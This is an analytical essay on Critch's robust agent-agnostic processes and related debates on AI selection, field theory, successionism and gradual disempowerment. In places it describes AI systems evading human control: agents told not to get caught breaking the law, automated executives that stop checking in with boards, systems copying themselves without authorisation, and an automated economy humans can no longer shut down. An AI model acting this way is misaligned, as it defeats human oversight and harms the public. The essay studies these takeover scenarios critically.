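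Gary Becker's 1962 article *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* showed that consumers who choose at random can produce a predictable market without any selection. A consumer with income *I* spends a random fraction α of it on one good and the rest on another. At a price *p*, this buys α*I*/*p* units of the first good. If every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average consumer buys *I*/(2*p*) units. With an income of 100, that is 10 units at a price of 5 and 5 units at a price of 10. Demand falls as the price rises, even though no consumer prefers one good to the other. Peck (2006) shows that only the average fraction matters, and that the result matches the demand of a careful consumer who always spends half of their income on each good.

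The budget produces the pattern here, and nothing corrects a consumer who departs from it. Gode and Sunder's random traders, described earlier, are similar. The ban on loss-making trades accounted for most of the market's efficiency, and no trader had to go bankrupt and be replaced by a better one. These markets are agent-agnostic because of a constraint, so it would be wrong to call them cases of selection.

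Critics also found limits to Becker's result. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, reports the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because the consumers in his model take prices as given. Sundstrom (2014) adds that a downward-sloping demand curve doesn't mean the market allocates goods efficiently. Some economists have used the model to defend treating people as if they were rational, but Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, judge that defence weak. If random and rational consumers produce the same demand curve, the curve can't show which kind produced it. A similar problem applies to RAAPs, because growing automation can't show whether companies are being weeded out or are copying each other.

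Selection isn't always agent-agnostic. Alchian's travellers have to take different roads, because if none of them happens to choose the one with petrol, nobody gets through. If every company in an industry keeps human oversight, the covariance in the Price equation is zero and selection has nothing to act on. Alchian also stressed that success is relative to the competitors present, comparing it to a race that the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf".

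Sometimes the starting mix decides which variant wins. Critch and Russell expect automated companies to prefer automated partners. Suppose a company with human managers grows at 25 per cent a year regardless of what others do, while an automated company grows at 10 per cent plus 0.3 points for every percentage point of the economy that is already automated. If 40 per cent of the economy is automated at the start, automated companies grow at 22 per cent and their share shrinks. If 60 per cent is, they grow at 28 per cent and take over. The same selection rule produces opposite outcomes. Replacing one company with another therefore matters a great deal when the economy is about half automated, but hardly at all when it is far from that point.

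### Whether AI systems are bred or wild

Selection could connect the structural and agent-centred accounts if it changes what AI systems are like, because competition would then produce the misaligned aims. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems seem likely to meet all three, since companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that sell.

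In one of Hendrycks's examples, a careful company tells its AI agent not to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has more options, so it earns more when breaking the law is profitable and goes undetected. Its company expands, and others copy the design. Meanwhile, people check the agents' work less as months pass without an error. Even if some developers build AI systems that put people first, systems with fewer ethical limits outcompete them. In slides for a 2024 lecture, he concludes that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection".

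He calls the traits that selection favours "selfish", a term he defines very broadly. Behaviour is selfish if it helps a system to spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless will often qualify. A system could be selfish in this sense while trying to do exactly what its owner wants, so showing that selection favours selfish AI doesn't show that it favours misaligned AI. The agent that breaks the law at its owner's request is a better example of an AI acting against the public than of one acting against its owner.

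In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion, because dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or don't breed from them. Selfishness is the expected result of blind selection, in which no intelligent chooser decides who reproduces. Companies decide which AI systems to develop and release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and GPT-5, so for now AI is domesticated.

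Boudry and Friederich also deny that a ruthless market has to erode safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Pan Am's security failures came to light after one of its planes was bombed over Lockerbie in 1988, and costly legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. In their view, such improvements depend on customers, regulators or courts rewarding safety.

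That condition fails in the Production Web. An airline passenger bears the risk of a crash and can choose another airline, whereas the web's customers get cheap goods at once and the harm comes later and falls on everyone. There is also no legal case against the companies. People can then knowingly breed dangerous systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI to be as lethal as possible. The automated chief executive is also thoroughly domesticated, because its board chose it and told it to stop checking in. Their reply therefore works well against Hendrycks but leaves Critch's story mostly intact, because incentives that people foresee can be enough to produce the outcome he describes.

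Critch's post quotes a scenario from the research group AI Impacts that combines both kinds of cause. A businessman called Bob uses a new AI system that gives him a great business but lets the AI's own values shape the future. This happens only if Bob ignores everyone else's interests and the AI has the wrong aims. Replacing either Bob or the AI would change the outcome, so this particular deal isn't agent-agnostic, though a competitive economy might supply many more people who would act as Bob does.

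The dispute continued in *PNAS* in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. They doubt that human breeders will stay in charge. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises two of their reasons. Farmers bred animals for traits that made them easy to control, while developers breed AI for the ability to think, which could help it escape control. Imperfect attempts at control also favour systems that can get round them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

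Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only move pieces, while an AI agent may have a bank account. He also considers the objection that thousands of people can now copy and modify openly available AI models. He answers that thousands of farmers bred crops and dogs without any central plan, and that many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that one type of AI will win everywhere. The second point depends on how much the tastes differ. Dog owners wanted everything from hunting dogs to lapdogs, but competing companies may all want the system that works fastest.

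Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that breeders can see only behaviour, but says dog breeders managed for millennia with the same limitation. He nonetheless supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves.

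In domestication, selection also acts among the breeders, because they compete with one another. A company may choose its AI with great care and still lose out to a competitor that chooses differently. In the worked example, this competitive pressure accounted for the −0.02. It did not depend on what any board wanted, though the boards' own choices accounted for more of the change.

### Whether capable agents could stop selection

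A commenter on *Intelligence or Evolution?* argued that evolution would end once superintelligent AI arrived, because such systems would want their successors to share their goals and could prevent mutations with error-correcting codes, which detect and repair mistakes in copied data. As an illustration, the commenter suggested that eliminating every future mutation might take 0.001 per cent of a system's resources. Another reader answered that accurate copying doesn't keep goals stable when a system's reasoning changes. The commenter replied that a system would risk such a change only a few times, if ever. Boudry and Friederich similarly ask why systems far cleverer than people would submit to "a bumbling process" when they could design their own improvements.

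Accurate copying stops new variants from appearing, but it doesn't stop selection among those that already exist. In the Price equation, it makes Δ*z* zero, which leaves only the covariance term. If two lineages copy themselves accurately but grow at 20 and 30 per cent, the second still comes to dominate the population. Ending selection would require equal growth, a single winner or an enforceable agreement. The commenter expected superintelligent systems to try to eliminate their rivals or to cooperate almost perfectly. Hendrycks also allows that unprecedented global coordination could thwart natural selection.

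Critch's version 1d contains a partial agreement of this kind. Three autonomous organisations divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid a conflict, but each then expands and fortifies its sector as fast as it can in case of a later war. They have agreed on who gets which territory but not on how fast anyone may grow. More capable bargainers might agree on both, and the farmland might survive. So even in Critch's story, the outcome may depend on how good the agents filling the roles are at making agreements.

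### What the notion adds

The charge of renaming fails as a general claim. A RAAP is a pattern, and selection pressure is only one of the causes that can produce it. Another is the walkers' shared wish to eat together. The charge is fairer to the Production Web, the case Critch most wants to explain, because its main ingredients were already in the ascended economy and its control loop is partly selection under another name. The notion does add a reason to ask of a market, an arms race and a group of friends alike whether the outcome would change if someone else filled the role.

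The notion doesn't specify a cause, so it also doesn't specify what part agents' aims play. The shared aim fully explains the restaurant walk. In Alchian's example, the travellers' aims hardly matter, provided that someone takes the right road. Among competing companies, the owners' aims matter to the extent that they can act on them and stay in business. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it is turned into measurable thresholds. RAAPs have the same problem, since Critch gives no way to measure how strong each mechanism's effect is.

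The omission matters when someone tries to intervene. Suppose a government pays the companies with human oversight enough to let them grow at 30 per cent, as fast as the rest. The selection term falls to zero. If boards had been dropping oversight because they feared being outgrown, most will now keep it, and the overseen share will stay near 50 per cent. If they had been copying a famous competitor, a tenth of them may drop it anyway, and the share will fall to 45 per cent. It would have fallen to 43.2 per cent without the subsidy, so the subsidy would have raised it by less than two percentage points.

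## What structural theories of power ask for and the notion leaves out

The subsidy example assumes that the government stands outside the industry and wants the right thing. Sociologists who study power would doubt both assumptions, because companies lobby over subsidies and the largest often help write the rules. These sociologists explain outcomes by structure, as Critch does, so their standards for an explanation are a fair test of the notion.

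### Fields

Critch borrowed the idea of a field directly from sociology. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a field as, roughly, a social arena where the surrounding structure, rather than freedom or chance, explains what agents do and what motivates them. Critch adds that "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs", where a mechanism is a set of rules for interaction.

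Suppose a city pays private ambulance companies for each patient they bring to hospital. The mechanism is the payment rule. Under this rule, the companies form a field because they compare themselves by number of trips, promote managers who raise that number and teach new staff to care about it. The process is that crews shrink and trips get faster in every district, whichever company serves it.

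One of Critch's two sources for the idea, John Levi Martin's 2003 article *What Is Field Theory?*, develops the comparison with physics. A magnet pulls on an iron filing according to where the filing lies, but it doesn't move a wood chip in the same place. Similarly, a person's position in a social field explains the pull on them, provided they care about what is at stake. Martin's *Field Theory and Self-Organization* (2016) traces the idea from early work on magnetism through Gestalt psychology, and describes the members of a field as "free and largely interchangeable units". That is close to agent-agnosticism, so Critch's use of the term has some basis in field theory.

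Critch's other source, *The Gist of It*, the opening chapter of Fligstein and McAdam's *A Theory of Fields* (2012), puts more weight on inequality. It describes a field as an arena whose members watch each other and broadly agree on what is at stake, who has power and which moves are legitimate. Incumbents have the most influence, and the rules tend to favour them. Challengers have less influence and mostly conform while they wait for an opening. Many fields also have bodies that oversee the rules, such as trade associations, university accreditors and bond-rating agencies. Fligstein and McAdam expect these bodies to guard the incumbents' interests despite appearing neutral.

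If that is right, Critch's chain also runs backwards, because the winners in a field shape its mechanisms. The ambulance company with the most vehicles will lobby to keep being paid by the trip. This complicates Critch's preferred remedy, mechanism design, which needs someone who can set new rules without answering to those who profit from the old ones. The market-like competition among regulators that Critch endorses could fail in the same way if companies choose their own regulators.

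The Production Web has no incumbents of this kind in its early stages. Some companies automate sooner and grow faster, but none uses its lead to obtain, say, a licensing rule that newcomers can't meet. Such a rule would leave fewer competitors and so weaken the control loop that is supposed to drive the story.

Fligstein and McAdam also point out that the boundaries of a field shift. The roughly 2,500 four-year colleges in the United States normally compete within small groups of similar institutions, but a bill that threatened the tax status of all of them would probably unite them. Companies in the production web might likewise compete for contracts but unite against a shutdown, in which case people could not count on playing them off against each other.

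Critch's biggest omission in borrowing from field theory is how a field changes what agents want. Critch's definition of a field includes motivation, but the companies in the stories keep whatever objectives their early training gave them. In field theory, people who spend years in an industry come to want what it rewards. If so, Critch's two remedies, agents that don't want to push humans aside and gentler competition, are hard to separate. A manager, or an AI system that its owner keeps retraining, may start out not wanting to push humans aside but lose that preference in a field that punishes it.

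### When structure explains more than names

A structural explanation isn't always the better one. *What is social structural explanation?* (Ross, 2023) discusses Jason, who takes the first bus to a factory shift that begins at six in the morning. The city cancels the route, the factory has no other shift for him, he can't afford another way to travel, and he loses his job. His own choice would explain the loss if the bus had been running and he had ignored it, but with the route gone, no choice open to him would have got him to work on time.

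Ross calls this kind of structure a causal constraint. Jason's choices are still causes, but the constraint limits what they can bring about. Ross rejects the view that structure explains people's behaviour because they are parts of a larger whole. Jason is also part of a family and a church, and neither explains why he lost his job. By the same reasoning, saying that a company automated because it belongs to a competitive economy explains very little. An explanation has to identify the constraint, such as a loan that falls due or a rival's lower price.

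The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a different account, called program explanation. For example, water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass hard enough to start the crack, but at that temperature another would almost certainly have done so if the first had missed. The temperature "programs" for the crack by making it nearly certain that something will cause it. Identifying the molecule tells us how the crack actually started, but not that the glass would almost certainly have cracked anyway, which we learn from the temperature.

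The same reasoning applies to the first companies to hand management to software. Suppose one company's move is enough to pressure its rivals, and each of *n* companies independently has probability *p* of making it within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The figures below are invented.

| Companies in the industry | Chance that at least one automates its management within a year |
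|---|---|
| Twenty, each with a 15 per cent chance | 96 per cent |
| Nineteen of these, and one that never would | 95 per cent |
| Twenty, each with a 1 per cent chance | 18 per cent |
| Two, each with a 15 per cent chance | 28 per cent |
| One of these, and one that never would | 15 per cent |

With twenty companies, it hardly matters which one moved first, because replacing it would have lowered the chance of the process starting by about one percentage point. The same replacement nearly halves the chance when there are only two companies, so an explanation that doesn't name the company omits a lot. The third row shows that the number of companies alone doesn't program for the outcome, since twenty reluctant companies are less likely to start the process than two eager ones. A full explanation therefore also has to cover why companies are eager, which field theory tries to explain.

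Program explanation makes agent-agnosticism precise, and another of Pettit's ideas does the same for robustness. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, Pettit (2000) imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The posts explain why the ball would have stayed on course if something had pushed it, but since nothing does, they don't explain why it started to roll straight or why it continues to. Pettit calls them standby causes, and they explain the resilience of a pattern.

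A robust process can therefore exist before anyone feels its pressure. Companies might automate for years because software is fashionable, even though competition would have forced any reluctant company to do the same. A board might also keep its human managers out of loyalty, and Critch could still be right that the loyalty would end when profits fell. To find out whether a process is robust, one would have to look at what happened to companies that departed from the trend, because evidence about boards' current motives can't settle it.

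Philosophers haven't agreed on any of this. *Macrostructural explanation in the social sciences* (2024) uses historical work in quantitative sociology to argue against both the constraint view and the idea that structures program for outcomes.

### Tight and loose constraints

Structure may explain more of people's behaviour when it leaves them fewer choices. The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued in 1994 that rational choice theory, which treats behaviour as the best means to someone's ends, works best where scarcity severely limits people's choices. *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (Protevi, 2016) summarises their examples. Peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk, whatever their temperament. Political parties, which must win votes or lose office, are more predictable than individual voters. In such settings the pattern would persist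 if the people were replaced, because the environment selects for psychologies compatible with it.

Two invented companies show how this bears on Critch's story. Each has sales of 100, and human managers cost each of them 4 more than software would. The first makes a profit of 3 with software but loses 1 with human managers, so it eventually closes if it keeps them. The second makes 20 with software and still makes 16 with human managers. Whoever runs the first company has to automate to keep it open, while the owners of the second can choose either option.

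At the beginning of the Production Web, the companies resemble the first company. They have many rivals, some of which are already cutting costs, and competition leaves little room for an owner's preference for human managers. By the end, the companies are immensely productive and no longer need to please anyone. If they have that much to spare, they could leave the farmland and drinking water alone. Christiano asked why companies that could secure electricity would let food run out, and Satz and Ferejohn's argument gives his question more force. Unless something still constrains the companies at that stage, their aims have to explain what they do.

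Critch's version 1d does supply a competitive pressure, because its three autonomous organisations fear a later war and none can safely give up land that a rival would use. In the slower versions, Critch would have to show that competition among the surviving companies stays as strong as it was at the start. If competition weakens, a structural account can still explain how people lose control, but it takes an agent-centred account to explain why they die.

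### Who benefits, and who defends the arrangement

A critic using structural theories of power would ask who benefits from the Production Web, how the arrangement arose and is defended, and who is responsible for it. Critch writes a good deal about the benefits. Besides cheap goods and retirement packages, version 1d includes an organisation that builds free solar-powered houses for around a billion people and runs farms to feed them. Other organisations subsidise the houses because the better publicity benefits them.

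These benefits mostly explain why people don't object to the arrangement. A structural critic would also look for people who gain enough to fight for it. The obvious candidates are the shareholders, who barely appear in the stories. The largest shareholders would lose the most from a slowdown and could pay for the most lobbying against it.

Asking who benefits can also help locate a control loop. Pettit applies his idea of standby causes to slavery in the United States. Slaveholders often explained their conduct in religious terms, and he is willing to accept that they meant it. Their economic interests could still explain why, until the Civil War, opponents of slavery never caused more than a temporary crisis. The self-interest of a particular group was the feedback that kept slavery going, and an account that left out who profited would have missed it.

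How an arrangement arose matters because a process can be agent-agnostic today even though particular people created it. Ross discusses the gap in wealth between Black and white Americans. For decades, lenders denied loans in Black neighbourhoods, and restrictive covenants barred Black families from owning or renting many homes. Families who couldn't buy a house had none to leave to their children. Part of the gap would therefore remain today even if every current lender were fair, so replacing lenders is a poor remedy. But particular officials, banks and homeowners created those rules, and knowing what they did helps show what repair would involve.

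One rule in the Production Web has a similar history. Competition law does not restrain the companies because its main test is how they affect consumers, an approach called the consumer welfare standard. American courts moved towards this standard from the late 1970s, after legal scholars such as Robert Bork had campaigned for it. Critch's story treats the standard as a fixed background condition, but people chose it over alternatives that gave more weight to the power of large companies, and they could change it.

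### Gilbert's version names institutions

Critch's notion allows such an analysis, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert's version, which starts from monopolies, unions and captured regulators, is well suited to it. Another reader had compared the notion with *The Narrow Corridor*, in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where state and society keep each other in check. Gilbert, writing as tkgilbert, replied that the notion is more about the proper relationship between markets and states than about protecting individual liberty. He added that the need for antitrust policy refutes the idea that enlightenment values will produce a steady state in which liberty sustains itself.

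The new grounds for antitrust action he has in mind could apply if, for example, two automated utilities merged and cut the price of water by a third, leaving a city with no other supplier. A court would welcome the merger if it looked only at prices, but might block it if it also asked whether the city could still get water without the company's consent.

But antitrust action could make things worse. In the example of the two companies, the one with a profit of 20 could afford human managers. If a court broke it into five competitors and their profits fell to 3, none of them could. Breaking up a monopoly reduces one owner's power but increases the competitive pressure on the remaining companies, which is the pressure Critch wants to relieve. A regulator would need to know whether the danger in a given industry came from one company's power or from competition among many, and Gilbert's list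 of institutions is a better guide to that than the idea of a robust process alone.

### Responsibility without a culprit

If the Production Web killed everyone, Critch's agent-agnostic explanation would be competitive pressure. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young denied that such an explanation means nobody was responsible. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she tells of Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and can't find another she can afford within reach of her job. The landlords and letting agents she deals with break no rules, and some are kind to her, but she still faces homelessness. Young calls her position a structural injustice.

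Young distinguishes liability, which holds people responsible for wrongs they have committed, from her social connection model, which makes everyone whose ordinary actions help to sustain a structure responsible for changing it. People can meet this second responsibility only by acting with others. They don't all bear it equally, and Young suggests considering how much power they have over the process, how privileged they are by it, how strong their interest in changing it is, and how easily they can act together.

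In the Production Web, the boards have the most power early on and the shareholders have the most privilege. Workers who are about to lose their jobs have a strong interest in change, and those in unions can already act together. All of these groups could act before the companies become too entrenched to stop. When someone breaks a clear rule, as when drones threaten heads of state in version 1d, liability still applies.

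In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that Young lets people off too lightly, since people who keep failing to act should at some point be guilty of it. The objection applies to the automated chief executive. A board that drops its check-ins when a rival threatens to ruin it may deserve sympathy, but much less if it has also voted down ten proposals for an industry-wide agreement.

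Power can also favour one group over another without a ruler. In *Mute Compulsion* (2023), the philosopher Søren Mau develops Karl Marx's remark that economic relations compel workers silently. Workers need wages because others own what they would need to support themselves, and owners must keep up with competitors. This places workers under owners without anyone having to give orders. Mau's argument suggests that the production web has power over people as soon as they can't eat without it, even before its factories are well defended. By the time they are, people's dependence may make the defences almost unnecessary.

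### Winners who may not be human

When asked who benefits, Critch's defenders can fairly reply that no human does at the end of the Production Web, where the shareholders die with everyone else. An analyst who was sure that some class of people must be behind the process would look for a winner and not find one. It may be an advantage that Critch's definition doesn't require a winner.

The reply is convincing about the final outcome but not about the years before it. At each stage some people benefit, and their support helps the process reach the next stage, where they may no longer be needed. The shareholders would change sides if they saw where the process was leading and still had the power to act. So it matters when each group stops benefiting and whether it finds out in time. Critch later put more emphasis on people who accept human replacement, who might not change sides at all.

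Structural theories can also include nonhuman winners. Fligstein and McAdam observe that incumbents sometimes divide a field into separate spheres of influence to avoid getting in each other's way, while occasionally testing the limits. Critch's three autonomous organisations do almost exactly the same when they split the Earth into sectors. They hold most of the resources and defend their position, so they are incumbents. A definition of the notion could allow for such winners and still require an account of who they are.

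### Role-fillers who don't get tired

Structural theories mostly describe roles that people fill. Fligstein and McAdam note that people reproduce the system of labour relations each time they go to work, and that if even a fraction of them stopped, much of social life would soon bog down. Employees can therefore interrupt the process by striking, resigning or working slowly. In the Production Web, the companies buy out the people who have this power. The software that replaces them doesn't get tired or have a family to feed, and its owner can switch to another system if it refuses an order.

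People can also be generous in ways that a company's accounts would not justify. In Pettit's model, people usually act out of loyalty, politeness or a sense of fair play, and turn to self-interest only when the cost is high enough to alarm them. An owner might keep a long-serving manager who costs the company 1,000 dollars a month and reconsider only at 10,000. An AI system that calculated the cost of every decision might recommend dismissal at 10 dollars. Replacing the owner's judgement with the system's would then tighten the process by removing the owner's tolerance for small losses, even though no competitor had done anything new.

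An AI system could also be more stubborn than a person. If its developers had trained it to protect human control, it might keep doing so whatever the consequences. But the board would then become alarmed and could replace it. In Martin's terms, a system that isn't motivated by money or promotion is more like the wood chip than the iron filing. Competition affects it through the people who choose, instruct and retrain it. While they can do so, the field shapes the system's aims far more directly than it ever shaped an employee's. If they lose that ability, the system keeps the aims it has, and those aims matter much more.

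Fligstein and McAdam base their theory on what they call social skill, a uniquely human capacity to see things from other people's positions and win their cooperation. Critch's autonomous organisations would need something similar, since they place favourable news stories and give away houses to gain public support. If AI systems have this capacity, they can organise allies and change the rules of a field that humans built, as skilled challengers and incumbents do, rather than just occupy positions in it.

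It also becomes less clear what counts as an agent when AI systems fill the roles. The calculation for twenty companies holds only if they decide independently. If all twenty follow the advice of the same AI model, and the model has a 15 per cent chance of recommending full automation that year, the chance that any of them automates falls from 96 to 15 per cent. But if the model does recommend automation, all twenty automate at once, and customers can no longer turn to a company with human managers. Replacing the model at one company would restore a little independence, while retraining the shared model would change the decision at all twenty.

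## From the Production Web to gradual disempowerment

Critch's later accounts keep the closed loop of automated companies but change people's role in it. TASRA, the 2023 taxonomy in which Critch and Russell retold the Production Web, classifies harms to society from AI using up to five questions about the AI's creators.

| Question about the creators | Answer | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Are they a unified group, such as a company or an army? | No | Diffusion of responsibility |
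| If so, do they expect a major effect on society? | No | Bigger than expected |
| If so, do they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | Worse than expected |
| If so, do they intend harm? | No | Wilful indifference |
| If so, do they mainly act for a state? | No | Criminal weaponisation |
| | Yes | State weaponisation |

The method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure and break down its possible causes until all are covered. The opening question is needed because the later ones assume that the creators share expectations and intentions, and many separate companies may not.

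A second story in TASRA shows such a harm on a smaller scale. An algorithm predicts from public data whether someone will be arrested within a year. Employers use it to screen applicants, so innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them start to steal. The police also use it, and because unemployment predicts theft, they investigate more unemployed people. News of the arrests then leads the algorithm to predict an even higher chance of arrest for unemployed people. If a single employer treated applicants fairly, this cycle would barely slow down.

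In that story only part of the population loses out. To explain how everyone could lose out, Critch and Russell compare the automated economy to a colony that becomes self-sufficient enough to revolt against its home country. They compare people to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. The danger comes from both changes together, because people then depend on machines that can run without them.

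Critch and Russell propose that companies report their use of computing and communications, as they already report their use of money. An institution would then monitor the worldwide "algorithmic economy" and assess whether people could still shut it down or redirect it. That assessment would measure how robust the process had become without identifying who was responsible for it.

However, the taxonomy's question about intentions applies only if the creators are unified. Scattered creators therefore fall under diffusion of responsibility whether they accept human extinction or would be horrified by it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes a related gap, that TASRA has no variable for whether humans take part in causing a catastrophe, or how many do. The number of humans who take part is central to Critch's next account.

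### Industrial dehumanisation

In October 2024, Critch published *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, which explains why someone worried about extinction would start a healthcare company. It gave humanity about a 15 per cent chance of surviving the development of AI, and divided the remaining 85 per cent in two:

- **Early loss of control, 35 per cent.** People lose control of one of the first AGI systems, and this leads to extinction. Critch placed 28 of these percentage points before 2030.
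- **Gradual ceding of the economy, a further 50 per cent.** People survive the arrival of AGI but slowly hand the Earth over to it, and die out through pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or all three. Critch placed 40 of these points between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

The 50 per cent is part of the 65 per cent chance that humanity survives the early danger, so it implies a 77 per cent chance of extinction once that danger has passed. In 2021, Critch had estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of such a gradual extinction, against humanity's will. But he now called the process "effectively consensual" for at least a small fraction of people. Critch names a cause for the 50 per cent but doesn't calculate it, so the figure remains one experienced researcher's judgement.

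Critch calls the process industrial dehumanisation. The machine economy consists of the industries needed to build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy consists of industries that serve people but not machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. As the machine economy grows and the human economy shrinks, the machines eventually no longer need people as producers or consumers.

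This is the same loop as in the Production Web, with a new explanation of why people allow it. Critch expected between 1 and 10 per cent of humanity to tolerate the change knowingly and gain power by doing so, until they too died. Critch called their attitude successionism, meaning acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Some successionists think humanity deserves to disappear. Others would sacrifice it for a transhumanist future, regard AI systems as its children, or love one of them more than they love people. Critch also included selfishness and short-sightedness, and compared people with these attitudes to tobacco companies and oil executives who ignore global warming.

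The evidence for the numbers is weak. After talking to hundreds of colleagues in AI, Critch estimated that more than 1 per cent of developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, were willing to cause human extinction for the sake of other goals. Those colleagues weren't a random sample of developers, let alone of humanity.

Successionism gives Critch a new answer to Christiano, who had asked in 2021 why aligned machines would let their owners run out of food. The machines may obey perfectly, but their owners don't care enough about humanity, or even their own survival, to stop them. Critch concluded that solving AI obedience would not solve this problem. The account has become agent-centred in an unusual way, because the aims that matter belong to people and the AI systems only carry them out.

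### Whether it still matters who fills the roles

Critch's new story would stay the same if one successionist owner replaced another. But if people who want humanity to survive replaced all of them, Critch's stated reason for expecting extinction would no longer apply. The process is therefore agnostic about which individuals take part, but it still depends on the attitudes in the population.

The faster successionists' businesses grow, the less the number of successionists matters, although the takeover can't start with none. Suppose their companies double in size every year while everyone else's grow by 20 per cent. If successionists start with 1 per cent of the economy, they own half of it after nine years. If they start with 10 per cent, it takes a little over four, so having ten times as many successionists brings the date forward by less than five years. If their companies grow at only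 30 per cent a year, the same starting shares take 57 and 27 years to reach half. Critch's dates therefore require either a huge advantage in growth or many other owners who copy the successionists.

These figures also leave out what everyone else might do. A reader of *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. On this view, they would still need to agree that extinction was coming and on which policies would prevent it, and AI could help them with both.

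Successionists might also be a product of the process. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), argues that AI development creates demand for their ideas. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could end badly for humanity, yet they want to think of themselves as good. An ideology in which replacing humanity is progress resolves this tension and lets them see themselves as heroes. Kulveit expects ideas that relieve the tension to spread whether or not they are true, and the tension to be greatest among those closest to the work.

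If Kulveit is right, talking today's successionists out of their view would leave in place the pressure that produces new ones. This would restore much of the agent-agnosticism, because the structure would produce the attitudes that sustain it. But Kulveit also calls successionism one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. A developer can instead decide that the risk is small, or that it is better for the good guys to get there first. The essay supports its case with quotations from prominent successionists and doesn't count how many developers respond in each way.

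The 2024 account is at least narrower and more definite than the 2021 one, which did not specify which agents could fill the roles. It applies to a population in which some powerful people accept replacement and the rest fail to stop them. Surveys of owners and developers could test part of this claim.

### Keeping industries that serve people

Critch proposes building up the human economy so that rich companies have an interest in keeping people alive. The goal, in Critch's words, is "regulatory capture on the part of humanity", with people lobbying as a special interest group against machines. Governments could also require human involvement in industry, and social movements could celebrate humanity. Critch chose healthcare partly because better hospitals in one country threaten its rivals less than better weapons or propaganda would.

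One commenter asked how people could keep control of regulators without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, so people must keep some power, for example as the final customers of the healthcare industry. But customers have influence only while they can pay. Another reader objected that machines can multiply so quickly that anything specific to humans soon becomes a tiny part of the economy. If healthcare starts at 10 per cent of the economy and grows tenfold while the whole economy grows a thousandfold, it ends at 0.1 per cent and will have little political influence, however good its hospitals are.

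The commenter who asked about regulators also doubted there would be time for a slow extinction, because technology powerful enough to replace whole industries might kill everyone sooner, by accident or design. Critch agreed about extinctions completed within ten years, but said the forecast also covered deaths as late as 2050. Another reader expected people to delay an intelligence explosion only slightly, and wanted a few brave people to enhance themselves enough to keep up with it. Most people would then live as wards of the enhanced, and everyone's survival would depend heavily on what that small group wanted.

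### Institutions that stop needing people

Three months after Critch's essay, Kulveit and colleagues published a broader account that doesn't require anyone to accept extinction. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
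3. As AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others. Companies that profit from automation, for example, can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
6. If this goes far enough, people lose power for good, and perhaps the means to stay alive.

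The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies need workers, and culture needs people to make it and enjoy it. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that taxes AI companies to today's rentier states, which get their income from resources such as oil and have less reason to listen to their citizens.

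A state that needs workers has a financial reason to educate people, whatever its ruler cares about. In a hypothetical example, a state spends 10 on schools, and the pupils later earn enough to pay it 15 in extra taxes. A ruler who cares only about revenue will build the schools, and so will one who loves children. Once AI does most of the work, the same schools bring in only 1, and only the ruler who loves children will keep them open.

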